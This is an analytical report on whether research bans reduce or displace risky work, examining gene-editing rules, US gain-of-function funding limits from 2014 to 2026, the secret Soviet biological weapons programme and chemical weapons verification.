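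Researchers did move toward countries with looser rules, but only slightly. For each point by which the destination's rules were stricter than the origin country's, on a scale from −2.1 to 3.3, about 0.03 fewer researchers a year moved between the two countries after 2012. That is roughly one person every 30 years for a pair of countries one point apart. Added up over all destinations, it implies that Germany, which has strict rules, lost about 31 researchers between 2012 and 2019, or four a year. For comparison, about 70,000 job records in the whole dataset involve a move across a border.

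Even this small effect is uncertain. The same analysis of mental health researchers, whom gene-editing rules should not affect, showed no significant change, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one among gene researchers. Permissive countries such as China and the US may also have attracted scientists for reasons that the controls for income, research spending and university rankings did not account for.

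Countries with stricter rules also had fewer patent applications after 2012, by about 180 a year for each point on the scale, and perhaps one fewer clinical trial. These figures do not show whether the missing work moved or stopped. The score covers gene therapy and embryo research as well as heritable editing, and the papers include work on plants and animals. The study is therefore evidence that gene-editing rules in general cause little migration, but it provides almost no evidence about the few people who might want to start an edited pregnancy.

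O'Brien-Udry and Pratt found that countries with looser rules had more retracted gene-editing papers, which is weak evidence that displaced research may become riskier. But China and the US publish so many papers that they would have more retractions even if their researchers were just as careful as those elsewhere. The link between looser rules and the *proportion* of papers retracted was weaker and not statistically significant.

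Their second test measured how people react to a scandal. In July 2020 they showed more than 1,000 Americans a summary of gene editing. Some also read an invented news story, set in the US, the UK or China, about scientists who had edited babies to remove genes linked to cancer. Everyone then rated four statements from 0 to 10. The table shows how much the story changed the average rating, compared with people who had not read it.

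| Statement | Babies edited in the US | In the UK | In China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government should fund gene-editing research | −0.55 | −0.64 | −0.91 |
| Patients should have access to gene-editing treatments | −0.52 | −0.37 | −0.82 |
| Most US scientists work safely and responsibly | −0.38 | −0.06 | −0.45 |
| Gene-editing research needs stricter regulation | +0.03 | +0.04 | −0.05 |

A foreign scandal did about as much damage as a domestic one, and the differences between the countries could be due to chance. The UK version's effect on trust was indistinguishable from zero, as were the effects of every version on support for regulation. That support had little room to rise because many people in the comparison group already wanted strict rules.

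A drop of half a point to a point is modest, and people gave their answers minutes after reading an invented story. However, the real scandal had a similar effect. Among English-language tweets about CRISPR that contained positive or negative words, the average share of positive words fell from 61% to 50% after the news about He Jiankui. Scientists and companies working on ordinary gene therapy thus have a reason to discourage reckless work in other countries. Three of their trade bodies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing in May 2025 and repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Backlash can spread restraint in this way, but it also lowers support for funding and treatment in fields of research that nobody meant to restrict.

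### Why known violations are so few

Eight years after He Jiankui announced the birth of babies from embryos he had edited, his is still the only confirmed case. The bans may be the reason, but there are other possible explanations.

Medical demand for embryo editing is very small. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos and implant a healthy one. Editing improves on screening mainly when every embryo would inherit the disease. According to Undark, a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders estimated that fewer than a dozen US births a year fit that description. A 2020 report by American and British academies estimated that up to 200 couples in India are in this position for one blood disorder, and perhaps thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease. Demand for editing to produce taller or cleverer children could be much larger, but many genes affect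 such traits and experts doubt that editing would work. Parents can already pay for a legal alternative, embryo screening, which Nucleus Genomics sells for $9,999 and advertises as covering IQ.

The technique is also unreliable. Editing often changes some of an embryo's cells and misses others, and a clinic can safely remove only a few cells to check for this. Newer tools make fewer errors, and in 2026 scientists edited human embryos at the one-cell stage (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). But these problems only stop people who care about the result. He Jiankui went ahead with the cruder tools of 2018, so others willing to take the same risks could have too.

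The effects of the law are much harder to separate from those of professional norms. Scientists openly edit embryos in laboratories but do not implant them. Effective bans would produce this pattern, but so would a shared belief among scientists that implantation is unsafe or wrong. The shortage of money has a similar mix of causes. One of Manhattan Genomics' founders thinks uncertain regulation puts investors off, a venture investor cited ethics, and Denecke complained that few investors understood the technology. Patents also restrict the work, because the Broad Institute, which controls important CRISPR tools, forbids their use for heritable editing in its written licences.

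Mitochondrial replacement is a partial test of how much bans explain the restraint on embryo editing. It gave some women a rare chance to have a healthy, genetically related child, and when US rules blocked it, a doctor who thought it was ready moved the final step to Mexico. This suggests that weak demand and technical difficulty explain a good part of the restraint on editing, which has lacked both willing clinics and a convincing medical use. However, far fewer countries had rules against mitochondrial replacement, and the UK had legalised it in 2015, so the comparison may understate the effect of a near-universal ban.

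Poor detection is the hardest explanation to rule out. An edited child looks like any other, and health services do not test newborns for edits. But an edited pregnancy requires a clinic, an embryologist and consenting parents, and a company that wanted more customers would have to advertise its success.

The leakage rate depends on how many projects there would have been without the bans. If there would have been 20, He Jiankui's one hidden project puts known leakage at 5%; if there would have been two, it is 50%. No one has a good basis for choosing between these numbers. The evidence does show that edited births are possible and that some people want to attempt them. Weak medical demand probably explains some of the restraint, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the rest comes from fear of punishment. That may become clearer if the method improves, because technical difficulty would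 then explain less of any continued absence of edited births. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, said in June 2025 that the method could be ready for clinical use in three to five years.

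## US limits on funding for gain-of-function research since 2014

In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu might behave in people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, probably from birds, but it did not pass from person to person. Supporters said the experiments would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature and prepare for it. Critics worried that the altered virus might escape or that someone might misuse the published results.

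The US government had no general policy for deciding whether such work should go ahead. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces how it acquired one. An advisory board first asked *Science* and *Nature* to cut details from the two papers, but in March 2012 it backed full publication of revised versions, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. The dispute concerned few laboratories, so the affected projects are easier to count than in most fields, but a few decisions either way can change the result.

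### A voluntary halt, then a pause in federal money

In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers working in several countries, including the leaders of both teams, agreed to stop work that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. No law required this. They promised to stop for 60 days but stopped for a year. They always meant to resume, so the halt only delayed the research. In February 2013, a month after they lifted it, HHS, the US health department, published a framework with seven conditions for funding such experiments on H5N1.

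One condition was that the altered virus could also arise through natural evolution. Epstein considers this the most important condition and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus would almost certainly never appear in nature, studying it offers little protection, and it could cause an outbreak only if the research programme failed to contain it. The framework was so narrow that HHS had to extend it to cover another bird flu, H7N9, when that virus began killing people in China in 2013.

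The October 2014 funding pause followed several accidents at leading federal laboratories. Staff had shipped live anthrax samples that should have been inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a culture of a mild flu virus with H5N1. None of these accidents involved an enhanced pathogen, but they made it harder to argue that good laboratories could be trusted to avoid serious mistakes.

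On 17 October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for projects reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. The pause applied to every federal agency, but an agency's head could waive it for research "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Scientists with private or foreign money could legally continue, although the White House asked them to stop.

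In January 2017 the White House set out the kind of review a department would need to adopt before funding this research again. HHS adopted one that December, which ended the pause for its agencies, including NIH. No other department did the same, so according to Epstein the pause stayed in force for the rest of the government. He adds that this doesn't mean other departments had been funding such work or planned to.

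### How much work stopped

When NIH lifted the pause, its director, Francis Collins, said the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had later made exceptions for ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. That left 11 projects stopped for up to three years. Two of these went to the new HHS review in 2018 and were approved with changes meant to raise their benefits and lower their risks. It is less clear what happened to the other nine, some of which may have expired, changed course or fallen outside the new definition.

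The pause therefore ended at most nine of the 21 projects permanently, and perhaps none. It delayed more work than it ended. But NIH was already funding all 21 projects, so the count leaves out any experiments that scientists never proposed because they expected a refusal. This deterrent effect could be larger than the visible one or close to zero, and it can't be measured from grant records.

Researchers could legally have continued the work with money from another funder. In stem cell research, state governments and private donors replaced a good part of the missing federal money. No state is known to have set up a comparable fund for enhanced pathogens, and the secure laboratories this work requires are expensive to run. But a private grant for one experiment could easily have gone unnoticed, since nobody had to report it.

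The review that replaced the pause covered even fewer projects. HHS considered only four proposals in seven years: the two frozen projects, one submitted in 2019 and one in 2024. It funded only the parts of the 2019 proposal that did not involve an enhanced pathogen, and it rejected the 2024 proposal, which consisted mainly of work on enhanced pathogens. Epstein reports that the small number surprised people who had helped write the policy.

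The pause and the later review covered different work, so the drop from 21 halted projects to four reviewed ones cannot be read as a reduction of about 80%. The pause applied to three groups of viruses and to any expected increase in harm or transmissibility. The review applied to any pathogen, but only if the altered version was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. Many of the 21 projects might not have met that test. Scientists may also have redesigned experiments to avoid review, which would be substitution, though possibly a welcome one if the new experiments were safer.

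### Whether the review missed relevant research

A survey of biosafety professionals, also led by Gillum, suggests that the review missed a good deal of relevant research. According to Epstein, 361 people answered a question about whether their institutions conducted research "that may generate enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens", the government's term for the work that needed review. Of these, 63 (17%) said yes. Some may have worked at the same institution, but Epstein thinks the 63 probably represent "many tens" of institutions. HHS was meanwhile reviewing less than one project a year.

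Epstein suggests that respondents may have misunderstood the definition and counted much milder experiments, or that most of the relevant research may have escaped review. He finds neither explanation reassuring. If biosafety staff, whose job is to apply such rules, misunderstood the term, researchers probably did too.

The first reading explains at least part of the gap. The phrase was easy to misread because it seemed to require that the starting organism already be capable of causing a pandemic, when the rule was about the end product. "May generate" is also a looser test than the policy's "reasonably anticipated". The policy exempted surveillance and vaccine development, so some respondents could have described real enhancement work that nobody had to submit. Others may have meant research that HHS did not fund, since the question, as Epstein quotes it, does not mention the funder.

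The second reading is still possible. Whether a project needed review depended on a forecast of its results, made by scientists and funding staff who mostly wanted good research to go ahead. Some researchers object that nobody can know what an experiment will produce before doing it. Epstein replies that the only alternative to reasonably anticipating the result is to "unreasonably anticipate" it. He is right that a safety review has to come before the experiment, but because the result is uncertain, two honest people could still classify the same project differently.

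Independent experts would have to apply the definition to a sample of funded projects, without knowing what NIH had decided, to measure how much the review missed. If they found 20 that qualified, the review would have caught a small minority of the work, but if they found five, the survey would mostly reflect confusion. The result would affect any estimate of how much the limits reduced research, because work that continued in the same laboratory under a harmless description was neither reduced nor relocated.

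In 2024 the government tried to extend its restrictions to more research. The new policy, which worried the biosafety staff in Reno, covered pathogens likely to cause "moderate to severe" disease and removed the exemptions for surveillance and vaccines. It also dropped the No Blue Sky principle, a choice Epstein finds hard to explain. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May the president ordered officials to revise or replace it.

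### The claim that the pause sent research to Wuhan

Some critics of NIH argue that the pause pushed dangerous coronavirus research out of the US and into the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the Chinese city where COVID-19 first appeared. NIH did help to pay for research there through EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit in New York. Over five years, EcoHealth passed the institute about $600,000 from an NIH grant called "Understanding the Risk of Bat Coronavirus Emergence".

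The dates do not fit the claim that the pause caused this. NIH's records show that the grant started on 1 June 2014, four and a half months before the pause, although Epstein writes that the pause was already in effect when NIH first issued it. Peter Daszak, who ran EcoHealth, had been publishing on bat coronaviruses with the institute's scientists since 2005.

The pause could still have shifted work to Wuhan later if it had stopped American laboratories while the Chinese part of the grant continued. But the closest American equivalent, by Ralph Baric's group at the University of North Carolina, stayed in the United States. Those experiments had begun before the pause, and NIH reviewed them and allowed them to continue.

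NIH's treatment of the Wuhan experiments is better evidence about the definition. The institute was making hybrids of different bat coronaviruses and testing them in mice engineered to resemble humans in one respect. In 2016 NIH staff asked whether the pause covered this work. NIH decided it did not. Similar hybrids had been less harmful in earlier studies, so NIH did not expect these to be enhanced. As a precaution, it required EcoHealth to stop the work and report back if any hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. NIH reached the same decision, with the same condition, when it renewed the grant under the later HHS review.

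In October 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one hybrid virus had become sicker than mice infected with the original virus, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the result in 2018. NIH was relying on EcoHealth, its grantee in New York, to pass on results from a laboratory in China.

The same ambiguity produced a shouting match in the Senate in July 2021. Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute that awarded the grant, denied it. Epstein explains that Paul meant research that made a virus more harmful in some way, as this work did, while Fauci meant research that required the special review, which NIH had decided this work did not need. Epstein thinks NIH was entitled to make that judgement, given how much the rule left to interpretation.

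The institute also had Chinese funding. Its scientists' 2017 paper on these hybrids acknowledges support from China's National Natural Science Foundation, its science ministry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, alongside NIH and the US Agency for International Development. The list does not show which funder paid for which experiment. US funding rules could not have applied to experiments that China alone paid for. Those experiments would count as displacement only if China funded more of them because of the pause, and nobody has shown that it did.

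Knowing the origin of COVID-19 would not settle whether the pause reduced or displaced dangerous research. Proof of a laboratory accident would not establish who had funded the experiment or whether it would have happened without the pause, and proof that the virus came from a market would not establish that the pause had reduced dangerous research. According to Epstein, there was still no definitive evidence for either a laboratory or a natural origin five years after the pandemic began. NIH maintains that the viruses studied under its grant were too different genetically to have produced the one that causes COVID-19.

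### What counts of papers can add

The largest survey of the field is *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It used machine learning and expert review to find about 7,000 relevant papers published between 2000 and mid-2022. Authors at US institutions contributed to 53% of them and authors at Chinese institutions to 21%, with some papers counting towards both.

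These shares help show how much of the world's research a US rule might reach, but they can't measure the effect of the pause. Because they combine 22 years of papers, they don't show whether output fell after 2014 or rose elsewhere, and the map has no comparison field that the pause didn't cover. The map also includes far more than the disputed work. It covers routine work, such as adapting a flu strain to mice to test a drug, and loss-of-function research, which weakens pathogens and appears in more of the papers than gain-of-function research does. About 24% of the papers relate to vaccine development.

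The pause was also small compared with the set of 7,000 papers. If each of the 11 projects that stayed frozen would have produced five papers, their loss would remove 55 papers, or less than 1% of the set, and ordinary year-to-year variation would hide the drop. A better study would pick out the papers that met the pause's definition, then compare US and foreign output on influenza, SARS and MERS with output on pathogens that the pause did not cover. There might still be too few papers to give a clear answer.

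The map does help explain why narrow rules are hard to write. Scientists use the same procedures to strengthen and weaken pathogens, and they cannot always predict which will happen. Schuerger and colleagues conclude that limits on gain-of-function research would also restrict some of the safer work. But they estimate that limits on gene-editing tools would not affect about 21% of the experiments, which used an older technique.

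A proper before-and-after study does exist for an earlier set of American rules on dangerous pathogens. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress tightened control of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government lists as potential weapons. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 required laboratories to register the agents they held and staff to pass security checks, with criminal penalties for violations. These rules governed conduct, so they applied no matter who funded the research.

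*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010) compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the two laws, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium not on the select agent list, as a control. The study counted papers, authors, new authors and collaborations between institutions, and compared the number of papers with the research funding awarded.

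Research output on both listed pathogens grew after 2002, and more scientists and institutions took part. Collaboration with foreign scientists increased for Ebola. It decreased for anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria, which is odd because the new rules should have affected that work least. Authors also left the field faster than before, which did not happen in the control. The largest effect was that each paper on the listed pathogens cost roughly two to five times as much research money as before the rules.

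The rules evidently did not drive the field abroad, but they coincided with a large increase in biodefence funding. That money could explain the growth in output and might have hidden a loss that the rules caused. It could also explain part of the higher cost, since new programmes spend heavily on buildings and training before they publish much. The study is therefore good evidence that researchers will put up with burdensome rules when funding is generous. It is weaker evidence about the effects of the 2014 pause, which withdrew funding.

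### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research and to suspend projects that might qualify. Two days later NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would accept no new applications for such work and was withdrawing its instructions for following the 2024 policy. In June a second notice, *Implementation Update* (2025), set out how NIH would terminate or suspend existing projects. As quoted in the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), the definition covered research on any disease-causing agent or toxin that made it more harmful or more transmissible. This was much broader than the 2014 pause, which covered three groups of viruses.

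Huxiu (2026), a Chinese news site, reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* that 40 projects were still suspended in September 2026, about half of them on tuberculosis. Some scientists object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that a few of the projects studied antibodies and were not directly related to altering a pathogen. If the scientists are right, the order may not have reduced risk more than the 2014 pause did, even though it stopped more projects.

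| Rule | Research covered | Federal money covered | Projects known to be affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, 2014–17 | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses made more harmful or transmissible | All agencies | 21 halted, 10 later exempted |
| HHS review, 2017–25 | Any pathogen made both highly transmissible and highly virulent | HHS; the pause continued elsewhere | 4 reviewed |
| Order, 2025 | Any agent or toxin made more harmful or transmissible | All agencies | 40 suspended |

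The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaced the 2024 policy and turned the order into a longer-lasting ban on federal funding. The ban covers research that seeks, or has a substantial risk of achieving, any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society, for example by causing an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, making it resistant to vaccines or treatments, and re-creating an extinct agent. The policy counts mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules, as more harmful agents. Purely computational work remains eligible for funding unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern.

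Scientists must declare in writing whether a proposal might fall under the ban. If it might, a single independent, government-wide board reviews it and recommends funding only if it falls outside the ban. The board can also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not covered. Universities that certify falsely risk fraud claims and up to five years without federal money for the life sciences. These checks address the weakness in the HHS review, which depended on researchers and funders to refer projects, though neither had much reason to do so. The penalties may also lead cautious scientists to avoid permitted work that is close to what is banned.

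Scientists disagree about how strict the policy will be. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, cautiously supported the 2025 order. He said the 2026 policy could prove anything "from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thinks the government intended to chill all research on infectious diseases. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that the policy would impede the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the US should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting the research.

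The policy treats foreign research more strictly than any of its predecessors. Agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a "country of concern", or any such research abroad by institutions or people of concern. In other countries, agencies must check that an institution's safety oversight meets US standards before funding it. A grant like the one that reached Wuhan would be ineligible if the government lists China as a country of concern.

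Private research remains legal under federal policy, and the U.S. government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all of it. States can go further, and Schuerger and colleagues mention that Florida has banned gain-of-function research outright. The 2026 policy does require institutions that receive federal life sciences money to report each year any such research that someone else pays for. The government could then see for the first time whether work that had lost federal funding was continuing at the same institutions under another funder. Companies that take no federal money would not have to report, and the government will treat the reports as confidential business information where appropriate, so outside researchers may never see the figures.

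The full system was apparently not running in mid-November 2026, when CIDRAP had expected it to start. Agencies had until about 18 October to create the review board and until 17 November to publish guidance. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), suspended projects stay paused until both are in place. Harvard Medical School still listed the policy among future changes in *Immediate*, its running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, and told researchers to watch for guidance. By then the suspensions had lasted well over a year, so the funding ban had begun long before the process for deciding exactly what it covered.

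James Giordano and Diane DiEuliis, of the US National Defense University, argued in 2025 that American limits on this research do not bind other countries. They are right as a matter of law, and state weapons programmes would ignore such limits anyway. But other countries would not necessarily take up the work. The 2012 halt spread across borders without any law, and American funding has given NIH some influence over laboratories abroad. About half of the papers in CSET's broad map involve US authors, so a change in American practice could also affect many foreign teams.

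That influence depends on continued funding. The Wuhan grant limited how well the hybrids could grow and required reporting, although NIH and EcoHealth later disagreed about whether EcoHealth had complied. A laboratory in a country of concern that loses its American funding is no longer bound by such conditions and may continue the work with its own government's money. The 2026 policy ensures that American taxpayers do not pay for the work, but the annual reports it requires will cover only institutions that still receive American funds.

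## The biological weapons ban and the secret Soviet programme

US limits on funding for civilian pathogen research apply only to work that receives American money, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention binds its member governments. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, and to destroy any they have. The convention now has 189 members, according to the UN disarmament office's web page *Biological Weapons Convention*.

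The treaty has no inspection system. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult it or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Britain's original draft included on-site verification and a ban on research. The US and the Soviet Union dropped both when they negotiated the final text, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The final treaty lets a member study a dangerous pathogen to develop a vaccine but not to develop a weapon, and the two kinds of work can look alike from outside.

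### One programme closed and another expanded

The US gave up its offensive programme before the treaty existed. The U.S. Department of State's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) records President Nixon's decision of 25 November 1969 to renounce biological warfare and confine the work to defence. The decision still allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of pathogens where defence required it. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes growing pressure on Nixon over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. His government had also concluded that biological weapons had little military use. The US destroyed its stocks by 1972, with American and foreign reporters watching. The treaty therefore did not cause this reduction, although it may have made Nixon's decision harder for a later president to reverse.

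The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme since 1928 and decided to expand it at about the time Nixon closed the American one. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to some time in 1969–71, and Leitenberg dates it to the end of 1971. In either case, Soviet leaders decided before they signed the treaty. They wanted to apply genetic engineering, then a new Western technique, to weapons. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that reported to the military.

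Estimates of the programme's size vary, partly because they count different things. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover, while Leitenberg puts the total at 40 to 50 facilities plus a large test site. Estimates of Biopreparat's staff range from about 30,000 to 50,000. The highest figure, from the National Academies' *Acceptable Limits on Biological Research* (2022), includes support staff, so the number of weapons scientists would have been much smaller. Even by the low estimates, the violation was very large, and it lasted about 17 years after the treaty took effect.

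### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million east of Moscow, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB, the Soviet security service, seized the hospital records, and the death toll is still uncertain. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites witnesses' estimate of about 105 deaths and an article's estimate of up to a thousand.

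US intelligence agencies soon concluded that anthrax had escaped from a military laboratory in the city. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how the CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review the evidence. He was sceptical because the reports were mostly second-hand and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988, after Soviet scientists presented the meat explanation at meetings in the US, Meselson called it "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax. His doubts were reasonable at the time, since the same agencies had accused Soviet allies of using toxin weapons in Southeast Asia, a charge investigators never substantiated.

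Meselson could not visit the city until June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructs the outbreak from a government list of the dead, gravestones, autopsy notes and interviews with families. It documents 66 deaths and 11 survivors, and maps where 66 of these 77 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. It places 60 of them in a strip about four kilometres long, running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

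Investigators used wind records to date the release to Monday 2 April. The wind blew along the strip where the cases lay for most of that day, and rarely did so again that month. Five of the patients lived and worked outside the strip but had attended army reserve classes inside it, and those classes began that Monday. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days later. Contaminated meat would not explain why the cases lay downwind of a laboratory.

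Meselson and colleagues traced the anthrax to the laboratory but did not show that it was breaking the treaty. They wrote that nobody yet knew what work the laboratory had been doing. They estimated that less than a gram had escaped, an amount that could have come from permitted defensive research. American weapons specialists thought far more had escaped. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said the site had produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

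Boris Yeltsin, the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, later said the head of the KGB had ordered the Sverdlovsk production facilities scrapped, but that the laboratories "were simply moved". Wampler and Blanton report that a new site in Kazakhstan took over the production. The accident led the Soviet Union to relocate work that it had continued despite the treaty.

### Defectors and an admission

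Western governments learned the programme's scale from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme about ten times as large as Western intelligence had suspected. Alibek defected to the US in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account.

In March 1990, the US and Britain privately asked Moscow to close the programme. By Leitenberg's count, they pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, and his foreign minister on as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed. Internal papers published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that his foreign and defence ministers knew about the concealment and discussed it. The papers include a memo on biological weapons that a senior colleague sent Gorbachev on 15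 May 1990.

Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, admitted the violation in 1992 and banned the programme. That September Russia agreed to let American and British officials into its military biological laboratories, but talks about the visits made no progress between 1993 and 1996. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia withdrew the admission and said all the work had been defensive. The military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote in 2016, and he could not tell whether weapons work had continued there.

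The civilian institutes opened up, largely because they needed money. In 1995 Biopreparat's director invited the US National Academy of Sciences to a meeting after seeing other Russian organisations earn foreign income by granting access. Leitenberg says that American and European aid programmes eventually assured outsiders that the civilian sites were doing legitimate work. He also found that no more than a handful of Russian biologists moved to countries suspected of seeking biological weapons, and that none of these biologists had worked in the Soviet programme.

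### Whether the ban caused the secrecy

The Soviet programme was secret long before the treaty made it illegal, so the treaty cannot have caused that early secrecy. A secret decree founded the programme in 1928. In 1938 the defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, boasted that the country was "fully prepared" to use biological weapons in reply to an attack, and the civilian leadership considered this a gross indiscretion. By the 1950s the government was hiding reserve weapons plants inside civilian factories.

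The ban probably made the Soviet programme more secretive. Zilinskas reports that the programme was classified above even nuclear weapons because, unlike them, it was about to become illegal. Soviet leaders also gave up any chance to deter enemies by showing them the weapons.

The treaty is a less convincing explanation for the expansion, which Zilinskas attributes mainly to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted the Soviet Union to catch up with Western molecular biology and thought that only the military would pay for it. People who knew the programme say he remarked that if scientists offered the party leadership ten drugs they would get nothing, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, was defending it against colleagues who considered it useless now that the country had nuclear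 weapons. Both men had reasons to want a bigger programme with or without a treaty.

However, American disarmament may have made the Soviet expansion more attractive. Zilinskas lists, among the likely reasons for the decision, the chance to surprise an enemy with weapons it did not know about and could not defend against. A rival that had closed its own programme might be easier to surprise. Soviet leaders made the decision before signing the treaty, but they could already expect a ban because Britain had published its draft in August 1969.

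There is little evidence for any of these accounts of motive. The papers on the original decision remain classified, and the former scientists Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed were not senior enough to have seen them.

### The belief that the Americans were cheating

Former scientists from the secret laboratories told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that they all had to attend KGB briefings. The KGB told them that the US was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some thought this a crude appeal to patriotism. When a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial.

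The US government had encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to suggest that the offensive programme was continuing in secret. Leitenberg calls this "incomprehensibly foolish". The White House and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. By then, Soviet leaders may already have decided to expand their own programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in a book, quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), that a false belief about American work may have led to the "massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax programme.

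It is uncertain whether the American messages influenced the Soviet decision. Soviet Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention them, but these date from at least 15 years after the decision, so the omission is weak evidence. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the US had disarmed, while officials below them heard exaggerated threats that helped the military win money. People in the laboratories could therefore have sincerely believed in an American programme, while their leaders found that belief convenient. Inspections might have removed the excuse, since without them even an honest member of the treaty had no accepted way to prove that it had stopped. Soviet intelligence never found a site where the supposed American work was going on, but the accusations continued.

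A leakage rate is hard to apply to this history because it starts from an observed fall in activity. No outsider saw Soviet work fall, because the Soviet Union had never admitted to any. Only growth in the programme that the treaty or Nixon's decision caused would count as displacement, and nobody has a sound estimate of that growth. The rest of the programme would have existed anyway, so it counts as a failure to reduce the activity.

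### The chemical weapons treaty and its inspectors

Unlike the biological treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, has a system for checking that members comply. Members must declare their weapons stocks and production sites, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations, watch the weapons being destroyed and visit chemical plants. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, though none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

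By July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, including roughly 40,000 from Russia and nearly 28,000 from the US. Not all of this was due to the chemical treaty, since Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stock in 1985, eight years before the treaty opened for signature. But inspections let each country see that the other was destroying its weapons, and the biological treaty never provided for them.

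Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention still hid weapons. Libya joined in 2004 and declared a stockpile, but Muammar Gaddafi's government hid part of it, which its successor declared in 2011. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, yet OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, in March 2017. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared. Less than six months later, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a Soviet-developed nerve agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it.

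A change of government exposed the Libyan stock, and the use of the weapons exposed the other two cases. Routine inspection had found none of them first. Similarly, an accident and defectors exposed the Soviet biological programme. Inspectors are good at confirming that a government has destroyed what it declared, but much worse at finding what it left out. The hidden amounts discovered so far are small compared with what members destroyed. An undeclared 1,000 tonnes would equal 1.4% of the declared total. But nobody can measure stocks that are still hidden, and a few grams of nerve agent are enough for an assassination.

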